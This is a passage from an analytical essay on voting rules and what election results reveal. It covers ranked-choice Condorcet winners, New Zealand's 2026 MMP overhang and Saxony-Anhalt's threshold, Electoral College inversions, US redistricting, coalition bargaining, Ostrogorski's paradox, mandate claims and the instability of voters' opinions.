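A Condorcet winner among the candidates on the ballot is the voters' favourite only in a limited sense, because someone has already narrowed the field. New York's ranked elections are mostly party primaries, so members of one party choose among people who broadly agree. Alaska's primary cuts the list to four. Voters rank only the candidates who remain, so the rankings can't be used to test Riker's objection to this kind of narrowing. The elections also come largely from a few cities, with Minneapolis, New York, San Francisco and Oakland holding 257 of the 421 that Fox and Bruyns recounted. McCune and Wilson expect even long ballots to have no more than about three candidates with a real chance, which leaves few opportunities for a cycle.

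Many voters also rank few candidates. In a typical American contest with three candidates, about 35 percent of ballots name only one. A candidate can therefore win a head-to-head comparison with the support of less than half the voters, as Begich did against Peltola. In 95 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, the winner of the final round had the support of less than half of everyone who voted. Limits on how many candidates voters could rank explain some of this, since it happened in 57 of the 72 elections with such limits, but it also happened in 38 of the 110 without them. The winner of a 2010 San Francisco supervisor's race finished with 24.3 percent, so it would be false to say that most voters preferred her, even if she beat every rival head-to-head.

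It is unclear why voters leave blanks. Some people who name one candidate may not care about the others, in which case no majority preference exists for any rule to reflect. Others run out of space or patience.

### Voters who might have voted differently

All the recounts apply different rules to the same ballots. Brubach and colleagues expect Scottish ballots to look much the same under other proportional systems, but warn that a majoritarian system would give voters, candidates and parties different incentives.

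There is a little evidence that voters adjust less than theorists assume. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that Alaskans voted on the same three main candidates again in November 2022, with the August result to guide them. Palin's supporters could see that their first choices had kept Begich out of the final round, yet few seem to have switched. Because both elections used the same rule, they are better evidence of whether voters exploit an instant runoff than of how voters would behave under a different rule.

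Each election is also only one sample of voters, and a different pattern might have appeared if a few hundred people had stayed at home. Regenwetter and colleagues addressed this by using ballots from the American Psychological Association to simulate tens of thousands of elections. According to Graham-Squire and McCune, instant runoffs failed to elect the Condorcet winner in extremely few of them. That is good evidence that the agreement between the two isn't due to chance in who voted. But the simulations draw on the same rankings as the real elections, so they can't show what other voters, or the same voters facing other candidates, would prefer. Ingham's reservation about Regenwetter's earlier estimates also applies here, since both concern choices among only a few options.

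The 99 percent figure is therefore not evidence against McKelvey's theorem, which concerns budgets and other policies with far more options. Candidates bundle many policies together, and voters may well agree on the best of three bundles, but some other bundle might still have beaten it.

### What each side can claim

These data support Mackie's side for elections in which voters choose one person by ranking a short list of candidates. In such elections a majority preference nearly always exists, meaning that one candidate beats every rival among those who expressed a view, and an instant runoff nearly always elects that candidate. For elections of this type, the data contradict Riker's general claim that results under different rules seldom coincide.

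Riker's more careful claim, that we usually don't know which results depend as much on the method as on the voters, is easier to defend. Counting rules disagree mostly in close elections, where losers most want to know whether the result reflects a majority, so a low average rate of disagreement is little help to them. But where officials publish the rankings, anyone can now check whether another rule would have changed the winner, as researchers did in Burlington and Alaska. This check assumes that voters ranked sincerely. Riker's claim still applies almost fully to plurality elections, which are the vast majority of elections in the United States.

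Better data could narrow the dispute. Pollsters could ask voters in plurality elections to rank all the candidates, including those who lost in the primaries, which would show how often the winner was the majority's choice from the wider field. Researchers could also randomly assign voters in one election to different kinds of practice ballot to see whether people rank candidates differently when the rule changes.

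Cycles are harder to test for among policies. A survey could show several thousand people the same eight budgets, ask them to compare pairs, and repeat this with other sets of eight. Frequent cycles would be evidence that the theorems about policies with several dimensions apply to real opinion. Finding none would be weaker evidence that they don't, because a budget that beat the other seven might still lose to one not on the list.

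## How districts, thresholds and seat formulas shape who governs

When voters rank candidates for a single office, the candidate who beats every rival head-to-head nearly always wins. But in most parliamentary democracies, voters elect members of parliament, whose support a government then needs. The same ballots can lead to different governments depending on how the rules turn votes into seats and how parties bargain afterwards.

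### Two votes in New Zealand

New Zealand held a general election on 7 November 2026. It uses mixed-member proportional voting (MMP), which combines local districts with party lists. The Electoral Commission's *What is MMP?* explains that each voter has two votes. The electorate vote is for a candidate in the voter's district (called an electorate), and the candidate with the most votes wins. The party vote is for a party and largely determines how many of Parliament's 120 seats that party gets. In 2026, 71 of those seats belonged to electorates, leaving 49 for candidates from party lists.

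The commission allocates the seats in four steps, according to its *Sainte-Laguë Formula Explained*:

1. It excludes every party that has less than 5 percent of the party vote and has won no electorate.
2. It divides each remaining party's votes by 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Each of the 120 largest results earns a seat.
3. It subtracts the electorates a party has won from its total and fills the rest from the party's list.
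4. If a party has won more electorates than its total, the party keeps them all but gets no list seats, and Parliament grows by the difference. The extra seats are an **overhang**. They take nothing from other parties, and other parties get nothing to make up for them.

The commission confirmed the final results on 27 November (MacManus 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). The fourth column below shows the result of applying the first two steps to the party votes.

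| Party | Party votes | Share | Seats by formula | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 863,238 | 29.9% | 36 | 36 |
| National | 819,012 | 28.4% | 34 | 40 |
| Greens | 406,356 | 14.1% | 17 | 17 |
| ACT | 304,521 | 10.5% | 13 | 13 |
| New Zealand First | 277,565 | 9.6% | 12 | 12 |
| Opportunity | 175,093 | 6.1% | 7 | 7 |
| Te Pāti Māori | 18,310 | 0.6% | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **120** | **130** |

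The last of the 120 seats went to New Zealand First, whose votes divided by 23 come to 12,068. National won its 34th seat because its 819,012 votes divided by 67 come to 12,224, which is above that figure. It missed a 35th because dividing by 69 gives 11,870, which is below it. Labour won its 36th seat with a quotient of 12,158.

Labour was due 36 seats for its 29.88 percent of the party vote, and National was due 34 for its 28.35 percent. But National's candidates won 40 electorates, six more than the party's share under the formula. Te Pāti Māori, which campaigns for Māori rights, won five electorates on a party vote worth one seat. Both parties kept their extra seats, so Parliament grew by ten.

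National did so much better in the electorates partly because its candidates won 40.0 percent of the electorate votes (Farrar 2026, *2026 Final Results by type*). Under plurality rule, that was enough to win 56 percent of the electorates. In most of the 71 contests, the winner got less than half of the votes (Beban and Scriven 2026, *A better visual breakdown of the final 2026 election results*).

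The governing parties, National, ACT and New Zealand First, won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour's Kieran McAnulty won the Wairarapa electorate by 81 votes. If 41 of his voters had chosen the National candidate instead, National would have had 41 seats instead of 40. Labour would have replaced McAnulty's seat with one from its list, and the governing parties would have had a majority, with 66 of 131 seats.

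It could also have reached 66 of the 131 seats without any voter changing sides. If about 18,200 people who gave National their party vote had given it to ACT instead, ACT would have won a 14th seat and National would have kept its 40.

### The same ballots under other rules

New Zealand's way of handling an overhang is one of several, and the table applies others to the same votes. "The opposition" here means Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori.

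| Rule | Governing parties | Opposition | Opportunity | Majority | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rule | 65 | 58 | 7 | 66 | Governing parties with Opportunity |
| No party keeps extra seats | 59 | 54 | 7 | 61 | Either side with Opportunity |
| Parliament stays at 120, and other parties lose list seats | 61 | 52 | 7 | 61 | Governing parties alone |
| Other parties gain seats until National's 40 are in proportion | 68 | 67 | 8 | 72 | Either side with Opportunity |
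| Actual rule, but with a 7 percent threshold | 66 | 61 | 0 | 64 | Governing parties alone |

Official reviews in 2012 and 2023 each recommended the third rule as part of a wider package, but Parliament adopted neither package. Under that rule, the same ballots would have returned the government with a majority of one. Under the second and fourth rules, Opportunity, a centrist party that had never held a seat, could have put either side into office.

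Under the actual rule, the Opportunity party could give a majority only to the governing parties. Beban and Scriven point out that if Opportunity joined the opposition, the two sides would tie at 65 seats each. Yet the opposition and Opportunity together received 51 percent of the votes cast for parties that won seats.

Voters might have voted differently under another rule, because many of them took the overhang into account. According to the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, no party had tried to exploit the overhang in ten MMP campaigns. Then, in August, Te Pāti Māori asked its supporters to vote for its candidates but give their party votes to its allies. Hartwich (2026), in *Tactical voting could kill MMP*, estimated the left's gain from this at three or four seats.

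On the right, Coalition Tracker's *Maximise your votes by splitting them* advised people to vote for National's candidates and give their party vote to ACT or New Zealand First. Te Pāti Māori's share of the party vote fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2023, while the Greens' share rose by 2.5. Farrar suspects this shift was entirely tactical.

A vote for ACT therefore did not always mean that the voter liked ACT best. National's party vote would probably have been higher under a rule that gave no advantage to splitting. The table is better evidence of how much the overhang rule can matter than of who would have governed under a different rule.

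### A threshold in Saxony-Anhalt

The eastern German state of Saxony-Anhalt voted in September 2026 under a similar system, with 41 local districts and party lists. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 43.8 percent of the vote, and the Christian Democrats came second with 17.2 percent (Hill 2026, *German state election reveals a flaw in Party List PR*). The AfD got 39 of the 83 seats, three short of a majority (Vampa, *The Saxony-Anhalt Election*).

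The AfD's share of the vote would have given it about 36 seats if every vote had counted. It won three more because of the 5 percent threshold. Ten parties, which together received nearly 7 percent of the vote, each fell below the threshold and got no seats, so the other six parties divided all 83.

One of the six, the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), a breakaway from the Left party, won 5.3 percent. If it had fallen just below the threshold, the AfD would have had almost exactly half of the votes that counted towards seats. The AfD would then have won 41 or 42 seats, and possibly a majority, without gaining any votes.

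Hill would let supporters of small parties rank a backup choice. Most of the excluded parties were on the centre-left, and he thinks their votes might have given the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens and Left the three seats they needed on top of their combined 39. This was only just possible. If the remaining votes had gone to the AfD or BSW, nearly nine in ten of the excluded parties' voters would have had to choose one of those four parties.

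First past the post would have made a much larger difference. The Electoral Reform Society, a British group that campaigns for proportional representation, makes this point in *First Past the Post would have given the AfD nearly every seat* (2026). In Hill's count of the local results, the AfD came first in 38 of the 41 districts with 44.3 percent of the district votes, so a parliament made up only of district winners would have been 93 percent AfD.

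That count is accurate for the ballots people cast, but it may overstate what the AfD would win in a real first-past-the-post election. More than half of the voters supported other parties, which, under that system, would have had strong reasons to agree on a single candidate in each district. It's less clear whether they could have, because the Christian Democrats refuse to work with the Left.

The AfD won 38 districts in Saxony-Anhalt's 2026 state election, which didn't produce an overhang because its proportional share was 39 seats. If the party had won more districts than its share, state law would have added seats for other parties to restore the proportions, according to the encyclopedia entry *2026 Saxony-Anhalt state election*. New Zealand's law doesn't make this correction.

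### When the side with fewer votes wins

An electoral inversion occurs when the side with fewer votes wins more seats or the office. New Zealand had one between its two largest parties when Labour won more party votes than National but fewer seats. There was no inversion between the two blocs, because the governing parties won more votes than the opposition as well as more seats.

The best-known inversions are in American presidential elections, which the Electoral College decides. The leading candidate in a state normally takes all of its electors, so votes beyond those needed to win the state add no electors. Suppose three states have 100 voters each and equal numbers of electors. A candidate who wins two of them by 51 to 49 and loses the third by 80 to 20 wins the election with 122 votes to the opponent's 178.

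Candidates with fewer votes nationally won the US presidency through the Electoral College in 1876, 1888, 2000 and 2016. In 2000, George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 271 electoral votes to 266 despite getting about half a million fewer popular votes. In 2016, Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton despite getting nearly 2.9 million fewer.

In *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2022) tested whether the four inversions were a run of accidents. They modelled how state results vary around the national one and simulated many elections for different historical periods. When the national vote was within one percentage point, about 40 percent of the simulated elections were inversions. The rate was similar across periods, although the states, the parties and the groups allowed to vote all changed. They conclude that inversions have been rare mainly because close elections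 have been rare. Only about one presidential election in eight has been that close.

A candidate who narrowly wins the national popular vote has a 40 percent chance of losing in the Electoral College, so a narrow popular vote win predicts the president only slightly better than a coin toss.

Gore won more votes than Bush in 2000 but lost the presidency. This inversion doesn't establish that Gore was the people's choice, because he had 48.4 percent of the vote and the ballots didn't record the second choices of people who voted for minor candidates. Candidates also campaign for electors, so they neglect states that are safe for either party, and turnout might be quite different if every vote counted equally. The inversion does show that winning the presidency is poor evidence of having won more votes than the runner-up. Presidents usually have won more votes, but in close races they often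 haven't.

### Redrawing the districts

Each member of the US House of Representatives represents one district, so election results depend on district boundaries as well as votes. In 2025 President Trump urged Republican-led states to redraw their maps to win more seats, and Democratic-led states responded with maps of their own. By June 2026, Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from eight states, and Democrats hoped to gain up to six from California and Utah, according to PBS's *Republicans won the redistricting battle*.

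Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats that November anyway, and some commentators concluded that the plan had failed. Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, points to nine districts that Republicans had redrawn in their own favour but forecasters rated as toss-ups or as favouring Democrats, and Republicans lost all nine.

Redrawing districts can backfire. Suppose a party has 54 percent of the vote in a state with five equal districts. Under the old map, it wins three districts with 64 percent and loses two with 39 percent. A new map spreads its supporters evenly, so it wins all five with 54 percent. If its support then falls five points in every district, it keeps three seats under the old map but loses all five under the new one. Americans call such a map a "dummymander".

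But losing nine close races isn't enough to show that this happened, because Republicans might have lost those seats, or more, under the old maps. In *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, published by the news site Votebeat, Rakich (2026) compared the 2026 results with what the 2024 maps would have produced and found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the old maps. The new lines helped them in Texas and Florida, but may have backfired in North Carolina.

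A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), reached much the same conclusion. It found that North Carolina's map had backfired "if only barely", and that elsewhere the new maps had helped Republicans or made no difference.

Such estimates involve working out who would have won in districts that no longer exist. One common method is to add up the votes from a past presidential election within both the old and the new boundaries. Axios' *Trump's redistricting war leaves Republicans worse off* (2026) used this method in April and found that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have carried six more seats on the new maps than on the old ones.

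More redrawing had changed the balance by June. Axios calculated in *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) that Democrats would have to beat Harris's 2024 margins by 4.9 points to win the House, up from 3.1 points before the redrawing.

The method holds past votes fixed, but voters sometimes split their tickets, and a sitting member may be unusually popular or may retire because of the new district lines. It can therefore support an estimate of "several seats" but not an exact number.

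The two Axios thresholds also help show when a map changes which party controls the House. If Democrats had beaten Harris's margins by four points, they would have won the House under the old maps but lost it to Republicans under the new ones. Their actual win was large enough to take the House under either set of maps. So it's fair to say that voters chose a Democratic House in 2026, although the maps helped determine the size of the majority.

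### Bargaining after the count

New Zealand's final results on 27 November settled how many seats each party had but left open who would govern. The governing parties needed the Opportunity party's support to stay in power, but Prime Minister Christopher Luxon of National had repeatedly ruled out working with it during the campaign. He softened his position after the preliminary count and opened formal talks once the results were final, as Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) reported.

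No government had formed by 1 December, according to *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* (Chapman, 2026). In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought one was unlikely to form before the new year. Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, didn't rule out another election.

Other coalitions would also have had enough seats to govern. National and Labour together had 76 seats, and Labour, the Greens, New Zealand First and Opportunity together had 72. MacManus's claim that the left had no path to power depends on which parties were willing to work together, which was not on the ballot.

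Parties bargaining over ministries and policies are like the three people dividing a dollar, since a party left out of a coalition can often offer one of the partners a better deal. The result then depends on who talks to whom first and which deals the parties have ruled out in advance.

The format of the talks is a kind of agenda control. Oliver reports that ACT's leader, David Seymour, wanted a "spider's web" in which all the parties talked to one another, rather than a "hub and spoke model" centred on National.

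Saxony-Anhalt shows how far parties' refusals to work together can narrow the choice of government. With BSW's five seats, either the AfD or an alliance of the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens and Left could reach a majority. But the Christian Democrats refused to work with the Left, and BSW refused to support the Christian Democrats' leader, Sven Schulze, according to The Week's *First since 1945* (2026). The AfD's leader, Ulrich Siegmund, ruled out leading a minority government but invited Christian Democrats to defect. BSW signalled that it might cooperate informally with the AfD on some issues. In September it was still unclear who would govern.

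CBS News reported that before the election Sepp Müller, a senior Christian Democrat in the national parliament, argued that a clear AfD victory should give it the chance to form a government. Other Christian Democrats wanted no dealings with the AfD at all. Supporters of Müller's view could point out that the AfD won more than twice as many votes as any other party, while opponents could reply that 56 percent of voters had chosen another party.

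Both statements are true, but neither shows which government most people preferred. To find out, a pollster would have to ask voters to compare the possible governments in pairs, as head-to-head counts compare candidates.

The New Zealand ballots allow a rough version of this comparison. Suppose everyone who voted for a governing party preferred a National-led government to a Labour-led one, and everyone who voted for an opposition party preferred the reverse. The governing parties won 113,194 more votes than the opposition parties. Leaving aside the 1 percent or so who voted for parties that won no seats, Labour's side could have had more support only if at least 82 percent of Opportunity's voters preferred it. That seems unlikely for a centrist party, so there is fairly good evidence that more voters wanted National than Labour to lead the government.

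There is much less evidence that voters wanted the government the talks were meant to produce. National had campaigned against this partnership, and Chapman notes that ACT, New Zealand First and Opportunity contradict one another on a number of policies. Luxon told reporters that voters wanted more cooperation between parties, and some surely did, but voting for one of the four parties did not mean supporting a government of all four.

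Riker's more modest claim, that voters can at least remove their rulers, is also less certain here. National lost almost ten points, one of the largest falls in its history, but Luxon might remain prime minister because many of those votes seem to have gone to National's partners. Whether the government fell depended largely on a party with 6 percent of the vote.

Under a proportional system, voters can weaken a party but can't be sure of putting it out of office. Parties could make the choice clearer by announcing their partners before the election and keeping to them. Voters who supported National because it had ruled out Opportunity relied on its stated position, and when that position changed, they could do nothing about it until the next election.

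## What a result shows about the policies voters want

Election winners often claim a mandate, meaning that the result authorises them to carry out particular policies. In *Trump is making many moves and he says he has a mandate*, Montanaro (2025) found that Donald Trump had used the word at least 50 times in the four months since he won the presidency. Claiming a mandate treats a vote for a candidate as evidence of what the voter thinks of the candidate's policies. It also assumes that voters had opinions about those policies before the candidates tried to persuade them.

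### Winning with the less popular position on every issue

Suppose five voters care equally about three issues, and two parties, X and Y, take opposite sides on each. Each voter supports the party they agree with on more issues. The table shows which party each voter agrees with on each issue.

| Voter | Taxes | Schools | Policing | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
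| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Majority** | **Y, 3 to 2** | **Y, 3 to 2** | **Y, 3 to 2** | **X, 3 to 2** |

In the Ostrogorski paradox, one side wins an election although most voters prefer the other side's position on every issue. Kelly (1989) recounts in *The Ostrogorski Paradox* that Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named it in 1976 after Moisei Ostrogorski, a critic of political parties who thought that mixing issues in one contest caused harm.

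Nine of the fifteen opinions in the table favour Y. X wins with the other six because they are divided among three voters, two each, which is just enough to earn each vote. Y has more agreement than it needs from voters 4 and 5 and too little from the other three. A party whose votes are concentrated in a few safe districts loses seats for the same reason. With many voters and many issues, a party could win with only slightly more than a quarter of all the opinions on its side.

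The example's assumptions favor anyone claiming a mandate. All five people vote on policy and know where the parties stand, and majority rule is uncontroversial because there are only two parties. X still can't infer that voters want any of its policies.

Y cannot claim that the majority wants its programme either, since a majority voted against it. Suppose a third party, Z, sides with X on taxes and schools but with Y on policing. Z beats X by 3 to 2, because they differ only on policing. Y beats Z by 2 to 1, with voters 2 and 3 indifferent, and X beats Y, so the three parties form a majority cycle. Kelly proved that with three issues, whenever the paradox occurs, none of the eight possible programmes is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats every other. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) notes that only the programme with the majority's position on every issue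 could be a Condorcet winner. Any other programme loses to a copy of itself that switches to the majority's side on one more issue.

The full paradox is probably rare. Kelly drew 100,000 random sets of opinions for each of several electorate sizes. One candidate always took the majority's side and the other always opposed it. With three issues, the opposing candidate won 1.5 percent of the time among five voters and 3.6 percent among 21. With seven issues and 21 voters, that candidate won 0.7 percent of the time. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, which uses different assumptions, puts the chance below 2 percent for three issues in a large electorate and near zero for four.

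But a mandate claim can fail without the full paradox, because the winner only needs to hold the unpopular position on the policy in question. Edwards (2026), in *Did Donald Trump Receive a Mandate for Sweeping Change in 2024?*, points to 1984, when voters preferred Walter Mondale's positions on defence spending, the environment and civil rights but re-elected Ronald Reagan in a landslide. Drutman, in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, uses Ostrogorski's paradox to explain why American elections stay close although majorities side with Democrats on most major issues. A simpler explanation is that many people don't vote on issues at all.

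### Dahl's objection to mandates

The political scientist Robert Dahl set out what a mandate claim assumes in a 1988 lecture, *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, and in a 1990 article, *The Myth of the Presidential Mandate*. According to what Dahl calls the primitive theory, a presidential election does four things:

1. It gives the winner legal authority.
2. It reveals which candidate the largest number of voters put first.
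3. It reveals that a clear majority prefer the winner because of the winner's policies, and want those policies carried out.
4. The president's policies should therefore prevail when Congress disagrees.

Dahl accepts the first two claims and rejects the third, on which the fourth depends. Ballots don't record voters' reasons. Surveys can, but no presidential election was systematically surveyed before 1940. The study of that election came out in 1948, whereas winners claim mandates within days of the vote.

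Researchers have found little support for claims that an election win shows voters want the winner's policies. Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 both won landslides. Stanley Kelley, whose work Dahl relies on, found that large majorities of the people who cared about the issues supported some of their major policies. Yet no more than 21 percent of respondents gave any one of those policies as a reason for liking the candidate or the party.

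This evidence weakens the claim that people voted for Johnson or Nixon because of a policy, but it doesn't show that they opposed the policy. A majority can want a policy that had no effect on their votes. In that case, a president who wants to show public support for the policy should cite the poll, because the election result adds no evidence of it.

Edwards applies both tests to Trump's 2024 victory. Trump won 49.8 percent of the vote, a smaller share than 40 of the 50 previous winners since 1824 had received. In a Fox News poll taken just before he took office, 42 percent of registered voters called the result a mandate and 51 percent did not. In the same poll, 54 percent thought it was mostly a rejection of Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. Only about a third of the public supported ending birthright citizenship, one of Trump's clearest campaign promises.

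The polls were less one-sided on other policies. Some found small majorities for deporting everyone in the country illegally, while the Fox poll found 30 percent support. Majorities favoured cutting foreign aid, but clear majorities opposed closing the agency that distributes it. Edwards concludes that voters signalled a wish for more conservative policies in some areas, but not for restructuring the government. That is a fair reading, though several of the polls were taken after Trump had begun to act, so they partly measure reactions to his actions.

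### What is left of the idea

A modest kind of mandate is compatible with Dahl's criticism. Kelley's version of the traditional theory includes a rule that governments should not make major changes, except in emergencies, unless voters have had a chance to consider them at an election. A candidate who announces a policy, hears it attacked and wins can claim to have met this condition. Winning then gives permission to try the policy, which is close to Dahl's view that an election gives a president the right and opportunity to seek it by constitutional means. Trump could claim this permission for ending birthright citizenship, at least from voters if not from the courts. He could not claim it for buying Greenland, which Edwards reports he never mentioned in a speech or interview during the campaign.

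Another defence is that members of Congress may read a result as a message and change how they vote, whatever voters meant. Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2005), in *Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions*, tested this for the elections from 1960 onward. They compared how liberal each member's votes were at the start of a Congress with that member's usual record for the year, and counted the members whose early votes leaned unusually far toward the winning side.

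Two explanations competed. Members might be giving way to a popular president, or they might be reacting to signs that the public had changed its mind. The second explanation did better:

| Change in the election result | Estimated change in members reacting |
|---|---|
| Winning party gains about 45 more seats | 36 more |
| Presidency changes party | 40 more |
| A chamber of Congress changes hands | 19 more |
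| President wins less than half the vote | About 45 fewer |

A large margin for a president whose party already held the office did not increase the reaction, and even seemed to reduce it. These estimates are rough because they come from only 20 elections, in which several of these factors tended to occur together. Still, a shift of 40 votes can decide many bills.

Grossback and colleagues note that members of Congress may respond to a message that voters never sent. Journalists help create that message. The Monkey Cage's *Does Obama Have a "Mandate"?* (2008) found 204 news stories in the month of Barack Obama's election that contained his name and the words "election" and "mandate". A perceived mandate therefore gives voters influence, but not necessarily in a direction they chose.

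### How settled are voters' opinions?

The discussion so far has assumed that voters have definite opinions, even if ballots record them badly. The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65 percent of people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50 percent expected if everyone had answered at random. We would see a rate of 65 percent if 30 percent of people had fixed views and the rest answered at random.

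Converse also found that people's answers from 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 as well as their answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. He concluded that there were two main groups, one with firm opinions and one with none. This model fitted almost perfectly on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, and fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had firm opinions on that question. The firm group was not a clear majority on any of the eight issues studied. Its members also differed from issue to issue, with one person caring about race and another about foreign aid.

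Voters' loyalty to a party was much steadier than their opinions on issues. *Democracy for Realists* (Achen and Bartels, 2016) compares the correlations between people's answers in one interview and the next, where 1 means that everyone kept their relative position and 0 means that earlier answers did not help predict later ones. The correlations ranged from a little under 0.3 to a little under 0.5 for issues and were above 0.7 for party loyalty.

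The main reply to Converse is that the survey questions were flawed. If everyone has a fixed opinion but vague wording adds random error that accounts for 60 percent of the variation in answers, the correlation between answers in any two interviews will be 0.4, whether they are two years apart or four. Converse's evidence about timing therefore fits this explanation as well as it fits his own. Achen himself argued for the measurement-error explanation in 1975.

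If bad questions make people's answers inconsistent, everybody should be affected, but if the cause is a lack of opinions, the inconsistency should show up mostly among people who pay little attention to politics. Early studies used education to measure attention and found little difference, but later studies used factual knowledge about politics and found a large one. In surveys from 1992 to 1996, the average correlation between answers was 0.60 for the best-informed fifth of respondents and 0.25 for the worst-informed fifth. Both explanations seem partly right, since even well-informed people give noisy answers and many others answer without much of an opinion.

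Wording can also shift people's answers systematically. In the mid-1980s, 63 to 65 percent of Americans thought the government spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 20 to 25 percent thought it spent too little on "welfare". Before the 1991 Gulf War, almost two-thirds were willing to "use military force", but fewer than 30 percent were willing to "go to war". It is hard to say which answer in either pair reflected people's real preference.

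### Does the noise cancel out?

A vote total can be reliable even when many voters are unreliable. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people have firm views and favour a policy by 180 to 120, while the other 700 answer at random and split evenly. The policy wins 530 to 470, which matches the majority of those with firm views. In a national electorate, chance variation in the random answers would almost never reverse this result.

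This works only if the errors don't lean in one direction. If a slogan leads 55 percent of the 700 to oppose the policy, it loses 505 to 495, even though nobody with a firm view has changed sides. Responses to the welfare question suggest that such shared errors can be far larger than five points.

Changes in opinion may be more informative than its level, provided that pollsters keep the wording the same. Enns and Wlezien's *Who Gets Represented?* plots support for welfare spending from 1973 to 2008 and finds that it moved largely in parallel among low, middle and high earners, which random answers wouldn't do. The groups may have been reacting to the same events or to the same news coverage, and the graph can't show which, but it supports statements such as "the public has become less keen on welfare spending".

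### Judging the government's record

Voters might not need opinions about policy if they can judge results. Under this retrospective theory of voting, they keep a government that has done well and dismiss one that has done badly. Achen and Bartels doubt that voters do even this sensibly. In their most famous example, sharks killed four people off New Jersey in the summer of 1916. They estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the beach counties by about three percentage points that November, although he could hardly have prevented them.

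Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, examined all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012. On average, an attack lowered the vote share of the president's party in that county by half a percentage point, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also applied the New Jersey method to nearly 600 state elections without any attacks and found a "significant" effect in 27 percent of them, probably because coastal counties often swing differently from inland ones. Achen and Bartels (2018) replied that such tests leave out the history and politics of the case. That objection might justify the estimate for 1916, but one summer in one state is weak evidence about voters in general.

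The rest of their argument doesn't depend on the evidence about sharks. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, they found that voters give far too much weight to the economy just before an election, which tempts governments to time a boom to the vote. Partisanship also affects how people see the economy. A study reported in PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* found that Democrats and Republicans who disagreed about the economy after the 2024 election may well have meant what they said.

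Achen and Bartels conclude that most people vote according to the party and social groups they identify with, and then take many of their opinions from the party. In Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy* (2016), Achen says, "Ideas flow downward to the people."

### Do voters follow politicians?

People who agree with a candidate's policies are more likely to vote for that candidate. This pattern can arise because people vote on policy, or because they choose a candidate and then adopt the candidate's views. Suppose 100 people support candidate A and 100 support B, and half of each group favours a policy that A proposes. During the campaign nobody changes candidate, but some people change their minds about the policy, and by the end 75 of A's supporters and 25 of B's favour it. A survey taken then would find three-quarters of the policy's supporters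 voting for A, and a journalist might wrongly conclude that the policy had won A the votes.

Telling the two explanations apart requires a panel survey, which interviews the same people before and after an issue becomes prominent. *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz 2009) uses panels to retest four cases in which campaigns or news coverage had supposedly made people base their votes on an issue. Lenz's later book, *Follow the Leader?*, extends the method to wars, disasters and economic upheavals in several countries. Voters judged politicians on performance, but even when a policy became highly prominent, they rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them, and they often changed their opinions to match the politician they already preferred.

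*Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2014) limits this conclusion. It argues that when an issue gets attention, people vote on the attitudes they already hold firmly and change only their weaker ones to fit their vote. Zaller, who also thinks that leaders largely shape public opinion, allows that some attitudes are hard for them to shape, including those of people with a special interest in one issue. Trump's experience also suggests a limit to leaders' influence. Five weeks into his second term, according to a Pew survey that Edwards cites, only 54 percent of Republicans wanted to deport everyone in the country illegally, which he had promised to do.

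### Votes cast with the rule in mind, and votes not cast

Even voters with firm opinions may vote for something other than their favourite because of the voting rule, as some New Zealanders did in 2026 when they split their votes to exploit the overhang. Kedar (2005) asks whether people reason the same way when they vote in Britain, where one party usually governs alone, and in Israel, where 13 parties won seats in 2003. They may not. Suppose a voter wants a tax rate of 30 percent and expects a coalition to settle halfway between its two members. If one member will certainly be a party that wants 20 percent, the voter does best by backing a party that wants 40. That vote would look like support for a rate ten points higher than the voter wants.

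Abstentions are even harder to interpret. People who don't vote may be content with either side, dislike both, or think that one vote won't matter. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 citizens vote, and they approve a bypass by 33 to 27. If the 40 who abstained would have opposed it by 24 to 16, then the town as a whole opposes it by 51 to 49. The result doesn't show how the abstainers would have voted, and abstaining implies neither consent nor opposition, so a winner who assumes that a majority of voters is a majority of citizens is guessing.

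Abstention can also change what the parties offer. In Anthony Downs's model of party competition, two parties converge on the median voter if everyone votes for the party closer to their views. If people with extreme views would rather abstain than support a centrist party, the parties may gain by staying apart. Their programmes then depend partly on which voters would otherwise abstain.

### Which views need settled opinions

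Social choice theory takes each voter's ordering of the options as given. Arrow's theorem is true whatever voters are like, but it has little application to issues on which most people have no stable ordering. Mackie's defence of majority preference is likewise strongest for parties and candidates, about whom people's feelings are fairly steady, and weakest for particular policies. If Lenz is right, an election may even create a majority for the winner's policy, as supporters adopt their candidate's position. A favourable poll that a president cites a year later could then reflect the president's own influence.

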